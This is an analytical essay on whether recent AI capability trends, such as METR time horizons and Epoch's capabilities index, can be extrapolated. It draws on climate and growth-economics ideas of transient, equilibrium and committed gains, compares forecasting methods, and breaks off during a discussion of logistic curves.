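# Can short-run gains in AI capability be extrapolated to the long run?

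## What is being extrapolated, and how fast is it rising?

Many forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) pick a measure of what the best AI systems can do, calculate how fast it has risen in recent years, and assume that rate will continue. These projections can be wrong for two reasons. Some gains come from steps that developers cannot repeat for long, so the recent rate overstates the long-run rate. Also, some of the money, chips and research that companies have already committed has not yet contributed to any system, so today's systems understate the progress to come.

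The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR measures how long a software task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, that length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks about two years later. If the length kept doubling every four months for five more years, it would double 15 times and reach about 390,000 hours, or nearly 200 years of one person's full-time work. Doubling every seven months would bring it to a little over two years of work. Anthropic projects only as far as 2027, when it thinks systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

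People arguing about such projections often confuse the level of capability, its rate of progress and a change in that rate. The level is what the best systems can do on a stated measure at a given date, such as twelve-hour tasks in February 2026. The rate is how fast that level rises, and the move from seven-month to four-month doublings is a change in the rate. The distinction matters because an error in the level shifts every later milestone by the same amount of time, while the effect of an error in the rate grows with each year of the projection. If the true level in February 2026 were six hours, for example, every later milestone would arrive one doubling, or four months, later than projected.

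### What goes into a more capable model

Developers train a model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations over data, which include text, images and, increasingly, problems with answers that a program can check. The number of operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability gained per unit of training compute, and it rises when researchers find better model designs and training methods. Researchers are also an input, and they need separate computing power for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also counts coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, as an input to the company's research.

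Effective compute combines the first two inputs by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains this year's model with four times last year's compute, using methods that are three times as efficient. Effective compute has risen 12-fold (4 × 3), so a rival still using last year's methods would need twelve times last year's compute to match the new model.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write this as Y = F(AC), where Y is METR's task length, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is whatever function connects them. Taking logarithms and differentiating, they get:

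growth rate of Y = (growth rate of C + growth rate of A) × the percentage rise in Y per 1% rise in C

They estimate that A grows about 3.5-fold a year, and find that OpenAI's total research compute, for training and experiments together, grew at nearly the same rate as task length between 2018 and 2025. Task length doubled every seven months over that period, so compute grew about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grew more than elevenfold a year, if training kept a steady share of the total. On that basis, task length rose about 40% with each doubling of effective compute. These numbers are rough, and the estimate for A depends on the model's own assumptions. But they show that a trend in capability combines other trends, whose separate contributions can't be read from the capability chart alone.

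### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and reported a doubling every seven months since 2019. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has self-contained instructions and a program that scores the result.

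METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead. METR then gives the model tools and lets it try each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Finally METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve for each model, linking the probability of success p to the human time t:

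log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A stronger model has a higher α relative to β, and with a larger β, success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β halvings shorter. If β is 0.69, that is two halvings, and a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a four-hour one at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, is close to this, with horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and about four at 80%.

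A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people twelve hours, not to how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who already knows the project.

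### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and most benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure further progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had almost no room left to rise, and a forecaster who extrapolated them would have concluded that AI progress had stopped.

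The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. The index places 41 benchmarks on one scale, using models that were tested on more than one of them. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams. If two models both do much worse on a new benchmark than on an old one, the new one must be harder, and a model tested only on the new one can still be placed on the scale. The statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It also estimates how quickly scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

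The resulting score has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Epoch chose the 20-point difference between models released on those dates. If Epoch had assigned GPT-5 a score of 140 instead, every rate in ECI points per year would be half as large, even though the models would be the same.

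### Current rates

METR (2026) published doubling times for three windows of data alongside the new task suite. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, estimates that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, using data to 1 September 2026.

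| Measure | Window | Rate | Multiple per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 2019 to late 2025 | doubles every 196.5 days | 3.6 | METR, January 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | 2023 to late 2025 | doubles every 130.8 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 | METR, January 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | 2024 to late 2025 | doubles every 88.6 days | 17 | METR, January 2026 |
| Best ECI score | before April 2024 | about 8 points a year (15 ÷ 1.9) | no natural multiple | Epoch AI, data to December 2025 |
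| Best ECI score | after April 2024 | about 15 points a year | no natural multiple | Epoch AI, data to December 2025 |
| OpenAI's training and experimental compute | 2018 to 2025 | doubles about every 7 months (inferred) | about 3.3 | Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which years are fitted. A fit to the whole series implies that the time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, while a fit starting in 2024 implies 17-fold. The 2024 fit covers the fewest models, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for it. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR moved from its old task suite to the new one, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models dropped and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake. According to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon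 results*, the mistake had inflated recent models' horizons, and fixing it cut some of them by up to 20%.

Still, the slope of the trend has held up better than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in November and included the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected, because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if, for instance, METR's strongest professionals took the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

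The two measures agree fairly well. The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to one doubling every four months, and 8 points a year to one every seven and a half months. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures rely heavily on problems that a program can grade. Epoch AI found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, on which developers have focused much of their training.

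Newer evidence points to a change in the rate at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The report's main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning about what caused the change.

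### Where the measures run out

METR's chart now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best models pass nearly everything. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR has timed humans on five of those. METR's estimates therefore become very imprecise for the best models, whereas scores on an ordinary benchmark would flatten out near the maximum. Lee notes an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help but are expensive. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do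 one.

METR has begun to extend the suite anyway. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

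A less obvious problem is that growth is constant only on some scales. The horizon follows a straight line because METR plots it on a logarithmic axis; in plain hours it curves upwards more and more steeply. The logarithmic axis is the natural choice if each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting difficulty depend on human time more flexibly, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first "reasoning" models in late 2024, so the scale may explain some of the fast growth measured from a 2023 or 2024 start. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute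 that the horizon itself has grown exponentially. The ECI has a similar weakness. Changing its units would not affect the comparison before and after April 2024, but stretching the upper end of the scale would, and nothing outside the statistical model settles which scale is right.

Time horizons depend on which tasks are measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

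Even within AI research, the level looks much lower on real work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures to get a horizon of about 16 minutes, while an extrapolation from ECI scores gives one 33 times as long. He acknowledges that an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR times, which could account for a good part of the gap.

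If the remaining gap is a fixed factor, it only delays the milestones. Even a full 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that the benchmarks also overstate the rate of progress. His evidence is OpenAI's data from June to October, a short period for estimating a trend.

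## How do temporary, lasting and committed gains differ?

Better measurements alone would not separate temporary gains from lasting ones, or show which gains are still to come. The words "transient", "equilibrium" and "committed" come from climate scientists and economists, who have long dealt with similar questions. AI forecasters have not agreed on how to use these words. Borrowing them is also risky, because extrapolating from a temporary response tends to underestimate later change in climate science but overestimate it in economics.

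### Warming that lags behind its cause

Carbon dioxide in the air traps heat, and the oceans absorb much of that heat, so the surface warms with a delay. Climate scientists therefore give two figures for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The *transient response* is the warming in a climate model at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled, after rising 1% a year for 70 years. The *equilibrium response* is the warming after carbon dioxide has stayed at the doubled level long enough for the oceans to catch up. *Transient and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, an overview by the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, gives typical ranges of 1.0 to 2.5 °C for the transient response and 2 to 5 °C for the equilibrium response. In the laboratory's ESM2G model the two figures are 1.1 °C and 3.3 °C, so treating the warming at the time of doubling as the full effect would understate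 it threefold.

If the extra heating rises by the same amount every year, the lag keeps the planet cooler at any given date than it would otherwise be, but slows the warming only at first. Chtirkova (2026) derives this in *Analytical insights into the transient climate response*. The surface initially warms more slowly than the equilibrium temperature rises, so the gap between the two widens. Eventually they rise at the same rate and the gap stays constant. With plausible values for the depth and mixing of the ocean, Chtirkova calculates a response time of about 990 years, so after roughly a century of rising greenhouse gases the gap is still widening.

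### Growth that runs ahead of its lasting rate

In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, the economist Robert Solow (1987) recalled his discomfort with earlier models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. Those models implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saves and invests. Solow's own model allowed for diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. In his model, a country that permanently saves more grows faster for a while and ends up with higher output than it would otherwise have had. Its growth then returns to a rate that depends on technological progress and not on saving. A forecaster who extrapolated the temporarily faster growth would overstate growth from then on.

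Climate scientists and economists are describing the same curve. After a single permanent push, the level is lower than it will eventually be and the rate is higher. Climate scientists mostly worry about the level, and economists about the rate.

A temporary growth rate can also look steady for decades. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) breaks down the 2 percentage points of yearly growth since 1950 by source. More schooling contributed 0.5 points, a larger share of people in work 0.2, better use of existing talent and resources 0.3, and a rising share of people doing research 0.7. Only the remaining 0.3 points came from population growth, which supplies more researchers without any increase in their share.

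All of these except population growth have a ceiling, since people cannot spend more than their whole lives in school and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. In Jones's model, only the 0.3 points from population growth would last. He describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. The figure for better use of talent is a guess based on one study, and the split between population and research share depends on how much he assumes extra researchers raise output. His main point would hold even with fairly large errors in both estimates. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) had already shown that growth can stay constant at a rate above the lasting one, provided that schooling and the research share keep rising steadily.

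An AI developer could produce the same pattern in three years. Suppose its total computing power doubles every year, and it also raises the share it uses to train its largest model from 10% to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. Training compute quadruples each year, and the points form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In the fourth year the share can rise only to 100%, so training compute grows 2.5-fold at most, and after that it only doubles each year. A forecaster could have predicted this slowdown from the share, which could not double a fourth time, but not from the three years of training compute alone.

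A temporary growth rate can fade quickly or very slowly. Jones calculates how long growth in technology would take to fall halfway from 2% a year to a lasting 1%. This depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. It would take about 14 years using his and his colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy, and about 200 years using their estimate for computer chips, where ideas have become harder to find much more slowly. Someone forecasting the next five years could safely ignore a decline that slow.

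### One increase in inputs, year by year

Some made-up numbers show how the same observation can lead to errors in both directions. Suppose a developer permanently increases one of its inputs, such as its stock of chips, and the increase is eventually worth 10 points on some index of capability. The full effect takes time, because engineers have to install the chips and researchers have to learn how to use them well. Each year closes a third of the gap that remains. After n years the gain is:

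gain = 10 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)

This comes to 3.3 points after one year, 5.6 after two and 7.0 after three. Taking the first year's gain for the full effect would understate it threefold, the same factor as in the ESM2G climate model. Projecting the first year's rate for ten years would give 33 points and overstate the gain more than threefold.

| Years | Actual gain from one increase | First-year rate projected forward | Actual gain if the developer repeats the increase every year |
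|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 16.7 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 33.3 | 80.3 |

In the last column, the developer repeats the same increase at the start of every year. The yearly rise starts at 3.3 points, grows to 5.6, 7.0 and 8.0, and approaches 10. Projecting the first year's rate now greatly underestimates the gain, giving 33 points after ten years instead of 80. The level eventually stays 20 points, or two years, behind where it would be without any lag, as in Chtirkova's calculation for the climate. Progress also speeds up for several years although the developer adds the same amount every year, so acceleration alone isn't evidence that inputs are growing faster.

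Real developers make repeatable and unrepeatable changes at the same time. Suppose that in the first year of this programme the developer also moves idle chips into training, which adds 10 points at once and cannot happen again. Measured progress that year is 13.3 points. This understates what the year's inputs will eventually deliver, because 6.7 points have yet to appear, but it overstates the sustained rate of 10 points a year. Projecting 13.3 points a year for a decade gives a total gain of 133 points, when the true figure is about 90.

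The second year would also be misleading. Progress drops to 5.6 points, which looks like a sharp slowdown, and a forecaster who projected that rate over the remaining years would get a total of only 63. To do better, the forecaster would need to know how much of each year's progress came from the idle chips and how much from the recurring increases.

### Committed gains and four kinds of freeze

In the example, 6.7 points were still to come after one year, even if the developer added nothing more. This is a *committed gain*, the further rise to expect if a named input were frozen from today. The input has to be named because the size of the commitment depends on what is held fixed. For the same reason, the glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines separate commitments for constant atmospheric composition, constant emissions and zero emissions.

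In climate models, the differences between them are large. In *CMIP6 climate models imply high committed warming*, Huntingford, Williamson and Nijsse (2020) estimated the eventual warming if greenhouse gases and aerosols stayed at their 2019 concentrations. Treating all their models as equally likely to be right, they found an 84% chance of passing 1.5 °C and a 52% chance of passing 2 °C. In *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) compared 18 models in which carbon dioxide emissions stopped. Fifty years later, the simulated temperature was on average 0.07 °C lower than when emissions ended, with a range from 0.36 °C lower to 0.29 °C higher.

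The two results are compatible because the oceans and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide. When emissions stop, the concentration falls, which roughly cancels the delayed warming from the oceans. Keeping the concentration constant would require further emissions, and these cause most of the warming "committed" in that case. According to MacDougall and colleagues, many people misread the constant-composition figure in the IPCC's 2007 report as warming that past emissions had already caused. In *Stop emissions, stop warming* (2024), the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes a similar confusion over a paper by James Hansen and colleagues, who calculated 8 to 10 °C of equilibrium warming for today's atmosphere. Dessler thinks most readers took this warming to be unavoidable, although Hansen and colleagues also state in the abstract that a rapid phase-out of emissions would prevent most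 of it.

A claim that further AI progress is "already locked in" is just as ambiguous. At least four different freezes could lie behind it:

| Freeze | What stops | What can still raise the capability level |
|---|---|---|
| No new models trained | Training of new models | Better prompts and tools, light further training of existing models, more computing per task |
| No new chips | Purchase and installation of chips | New models trained with better methods, a larger share of chips for training, longer training runs |
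| Constant yearly spending | Growth in budgets | A larger stock of chips, better chips for the same money, better methods |
| Existing orders completed and nothing more | New orders for chips and data centres | Chips and data centres now on order, then the same things as with no new chips |

If developers trained no new models, they would eventually run out of ways to get more from the existing ones, so this committed gain is limited. Businesses could also use the existing models more widely. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. Wider use would narrow this gap, raising the value of AI without raising its capability level.

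The other freezes have no natural end, because researchers would still be looking for better training methods. A committed gain "if no one installs another chip" therefore has to be measured over a set period, such as the next three years. Its definition also has to say whether worn-out chips are replaced. Suppose chips last five years and a company has doubled its purchases every year, buying 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and finally 16,000, for a total of 31,000. If it stops buying, its stock falls to 16,000 after four years and to nothing after five. To keep 31,000 chips running, it would have to replace those that fail. Holding the number of chips constant therefore differs from buying none, much as holding greenhouse gas concentrations constant differs from emitting none, because both stocks shrink when nothing is added.

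In this example, the company's chip stock can grow for years even if spending stays constant. If the company keeps buying 16,000 chips a year, its stock grows for four years and reaches 80,000, about 2.6 times the present number. After that, purchases only replace the chips that wear out. Better chips would increase computing power further. The stock keeps growing because purchases have risen so fast that most of the company's chips are new.

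Completing existing orders can give the company more chips than constant spending at first, but fewer later. If it has ordered 24,000 chips for next year and 12,000 for the year after, it will have 64,000 chips after two years by completing only those orders, compared with 60,000 by buying 16,000 a year. After three years, it will have 60,000 if it completed only the orders and 72,000 if it kept buying 16,000 a year. A forecaster would need to check which freeze and which date each estimate of committed progress uses before concluding that two estimates disagree.

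### A method, a building and a hidden skill

Suppose researchers find a training method that makes training three times as efficient. The gain is one-off, because the method can only be adopted once. It multiplies effective compute by three, or about 1.6 doublings. In OpenAI's record, each doubling of effective compute lengthened the tasks models could complete by roughly 40%. At that rate, the method would lengthen them by about 70%. After that, progress would return to its earlier rate.

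If a given research effort produces a comparable method every year, those discoveries together count toward the sustained rate of progress, even though each is a one-off gain. Economists who study research model whether the next method will be as good and how many more researchers it will take to find. A few methods may also help more as models get larger. Adopting one of these would speed up progress for as long as training compute kept growing.

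If no developer has yet trained a model with the new method, the gain is also lagged, because the method has been discovered but its effect has not appeared. The gain is committed if chips are frozen, because developers can use the method on the chips they have, but not if they train no new models.

A half-built data centre, in contrast, has no working chips and has not yet supplied any computing power, so it is not a lagged gain. Its contribution is committed if developers complete existing orders, and also under constant spending if the yearly budget covers the rest of the work. It contributes nothing if no one installs new chips, but it still contributes something if developers train no new models, because once open it can give existing models more computing power per task. Spending half the construction budget doesn't bring half the benefit, since the building adds nothing until it has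 power and equipment.

The hardest case is a skill that a model already has but nobody has drawn out. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done poorly, scored three times as high after the software around it was changed to let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's settings.

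No one trained a new model, so an improvement like this is possible under all four freezes. Whether the capability level rose depends on the measure. The score with the best available settings rose, while the score with the official software stayed the same. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's later model 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning, which also cost less to run ($19,000 against $26,000). A chart that switched from one to the other partway through would show 37 points of progress that came only from changing the software.

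Further training makes the boundary harder to draw, because it can either make a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally or teach it something new. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a test based on what the model could practically produce beforehand. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so training it to solve the problem regularly is elicitation. A solution that requires ten steps in a row, each with a 1% chance, would take around 10²⁰ attempts, so training that makes it achievable creates a capability.

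Li and Liu also analyse training that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Such training makes a rare answer more common than a usual one if the rare answer's advantage in reward, divided by the weight given to staying close to the original model, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start. For an answer that starts out 1,000 times rarer, that logarithm is 6.9. Near this threshold, a small change can make the rare answer dominant, so elicitation can look as sudden as a new ability.

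This test gives the freeze on new models a usable boundary between light training for reliability and training that extends what a model can reach. The boundary isn't sharp because, as Li and Liu acknowledge, what a model can reach depends on the computing budget and on how people sample and grade its answers. They don't offer a single way to measure it. Someone who allows a million attempts will find more hidden skills, and therefore a larger committed gain, than someone who allows a hundred.

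Elicitation has added a good deal in the past. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 ways to enhance a trained model. They generally took less than 1% of the computing used for the model's main training, and improved it about as much as five times more of that training would have. These results come from older models, and elicitation could have more or less left to add to today's. If each new generation arrives with a similar amount of undiscovered skill, elicitation will also add to the sustained rate, although it can add only so much to any one model.

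### Where the climate analogy fails

In a simple climate model, constant heating leads to one final temperature, which depends on how much more heat the planet radiates to space as it warms. Forecasters have no comparable way to work out where AI capability would settle with fixed inputs, or whether it would settle at all. In Jones's model of economic growth, a fixed number of researchers would keep finding new ideas indefinitely, so the stock of ideas would have no final level, although it would grow by a smaller and smaller percentage over time.

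The "10 points in the end" of the worked example was therefore an assumption that no one could check after a year. A first-year gain of 3.3 points is consistent with a final gain of 5 points, two-thirds of which arrives in the first year, and with a final gain of 33 points, a tenth of which arrives in the first year. More years of data would distinguish these cases if inputs stayed fixed, but developers keep adding chips and changing methods, so new effects overlap with the old ones before anyone can see the final size of the old ones.

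AI's inputs also respond to its outputs, unlike emissions in MacDougall and colleagues' main experiment, which were held at zero however the simulated atmosphere and oceans responded. Better AI systems bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and they help researchers find better methods. The freezes interrupt different parts of this cycle. If spending is constant, extra revenue can't buy extra chips, but AI systems can still speed up research. If there are no new chips, developers might spend the hardware money on hiring researchers instead, which would raise the gain above what a forecaster would get by holding everything else fixed. If developers train no new models, better methods don't lead to better systems, however much the existing ones help with research.

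Finally, developers can cancel their orders. Carbon dioxide already in the air traps heat whatever anyone decides next, but an unfinished data centre needs further decisions and money. The closest climate equivalent is the future emissions of existing power stations, which MacDougall and colleagues treat as inertia in society, separate from inertia in the climate. Money already spent does make completion more likely. If a company has spent $5 billion on a $10 billion site, it gains by finishing if the completed site would be worth more than the remaining $5 billion plus whatever the company could recover by stopping now. A fall in the site's expected value from $12 billion to $7 billion would have prevented the project from starting, but might not stop it halfway.

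A forecast based on existing orders should therefore include the chance that some will never be completed. If ten planned sites each have an 80% chance of completion, the average outcome is eight sites. But cancellations are likely to come together, because a fall in demand for AI would affect every company at once. Forecasting ten sites in a good year and three in a bad one may therefore describe what is committed better than forecasting eight.

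## How do forecasters get from a recent trend to a distant level?

Forecasters mainly use four methods to estimate when AI will reach a distant level of capability. They extend a trend, model the inputs behind it, survey experts, or pool predictions on a forecasting platform. Each method rests on a different assumption about the long run.

### What each method assumes

Extending a trend takes the least information. The forecaster counts the doublings between today's level and the target, then multiplies by the recent doubling time to estimate how long reaching the target will take. This assumes that whatever produced the recent rate will continue, including rising budgets and a steady supply of new methods.

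Input models, often called compute-based models, use several trends instead of one. The forecaster projects training compute and algorithmic efficiency, estimates how much effective compute the target would take, and finds the year in which the projection reaches that amount. The projection can include known limits, such as a budget that can't triple every year. The weak point is the estimate of what the target requires, because nobody has built such a system yet. If that estimate is off by a factor of a million, the forecast date moves by just under six years when effective compute grows elevenfold a year, the rate implied by OpenAI's record, and by about 20 years when it only doubles each year.

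GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, combines an input model with a model of the economy. In it, investors pay for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. The long-run path depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation would take, and on how easily AI can replace human work before then.

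In a survey, the respondents do the modelling themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. Rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The results don't show what each respondent assumed about budgets or new methods, so a reader can't adjust the forecasts when budgets or methods change.

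On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a precisely worded question and revise it when news arrives. Each platform combines the entries and scores forecasters once the answer is known, so forecasts about the 2030s can't be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates of when general AI will arrive have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

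They also find that surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than they suggest, because people who answer surveys or forecast on platforms can read the same charts and models.

### From a time horizon to a date

The best-known simulation model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One version of the model started from METR's time horizons. The figures below are round numbers chosen to show the steps, not the project's own.

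The forecaster takes the current horizon, say 12 hours, and chooses the horizon at which an AI system could replace a top programmer, say ten years of work, or 20,000 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 20,000 takes 10.7 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach 20,000 hours in 43 months.

Next, the forecaster decides whether later doublings will take as long as earlier ones. The *AI 2027* team gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A system that can manage a one-year project, on this view, needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then N doublings take:

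total time = D × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r)

With D = 4 and r = 0.9, the target is 27 months away instead of 43. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, it would be 71 months away. The three paths look similar at first, completing three doublings after 10.8, 12 and 13.2 months.

If each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant ratio r, all the doublings together can never take longer than D / (1 − r), here 40 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The choice of target then has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from ten years of work to a hundred adds 13 months if doubling times stay constant, but less than four if they shrink.

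The forecaster then allows for AI systems speeding up AI research. If they make progress 1.5 times as fast during the final stretch before the target, work that would have taken 12 months takes eight. Finally, a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the required horizon, the doubling time, the shape of the trend and the speed-up from ranges the forecaster considers plausible. The share of runs that reach the target by a given year is the forecast probability of reaching it by that year.

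The spread of dates therefore comes from the forecaster's ranges, and running more simulations smooths it without making it better supported. The AI Futures Project has since moved towards an input model, in which computing power and research labour raise effective compute, which in turn determines the time horizon.

### How the choice of window moves the date

From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away and a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) is 7.4. METR's three doubling times, each fitted to a different span of years, give the following waits, which are arithmetic and not forecasts:

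| Years fitted | Doubling time | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 16 months | 2.6 years |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 2 years | 4.0 years |

The fastest and slowest rows reach a work-month about 13 months apart and a work-year more than two years apart. Starting from 16 hours instead of 12 would bring every date forward by only 0.4 doublings, which is five weeks in the top row and twelve in the bottom row.

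The longest window also mixes two sets of measurements. METR did not rerun the oldest models on the new tasks, so the 196-day fit combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. A straight line fits the combined series slightly less well than it fit the original.

Some evidence supports preferring the recent years. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for earlier years and one for later years, did best. But a forecaster who accepts this break has only about two years of data for the new rate, and must also accept that the rate can change abruptly.

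### Why a bend is hard to see

No exponential trend can continue forever, and the usual model of one that slows down is the S-shaped logistic curve. If h is the level, L its ceiling and k the growth rate at the very start, then:

growth rate of h = k × (1 − h/L)

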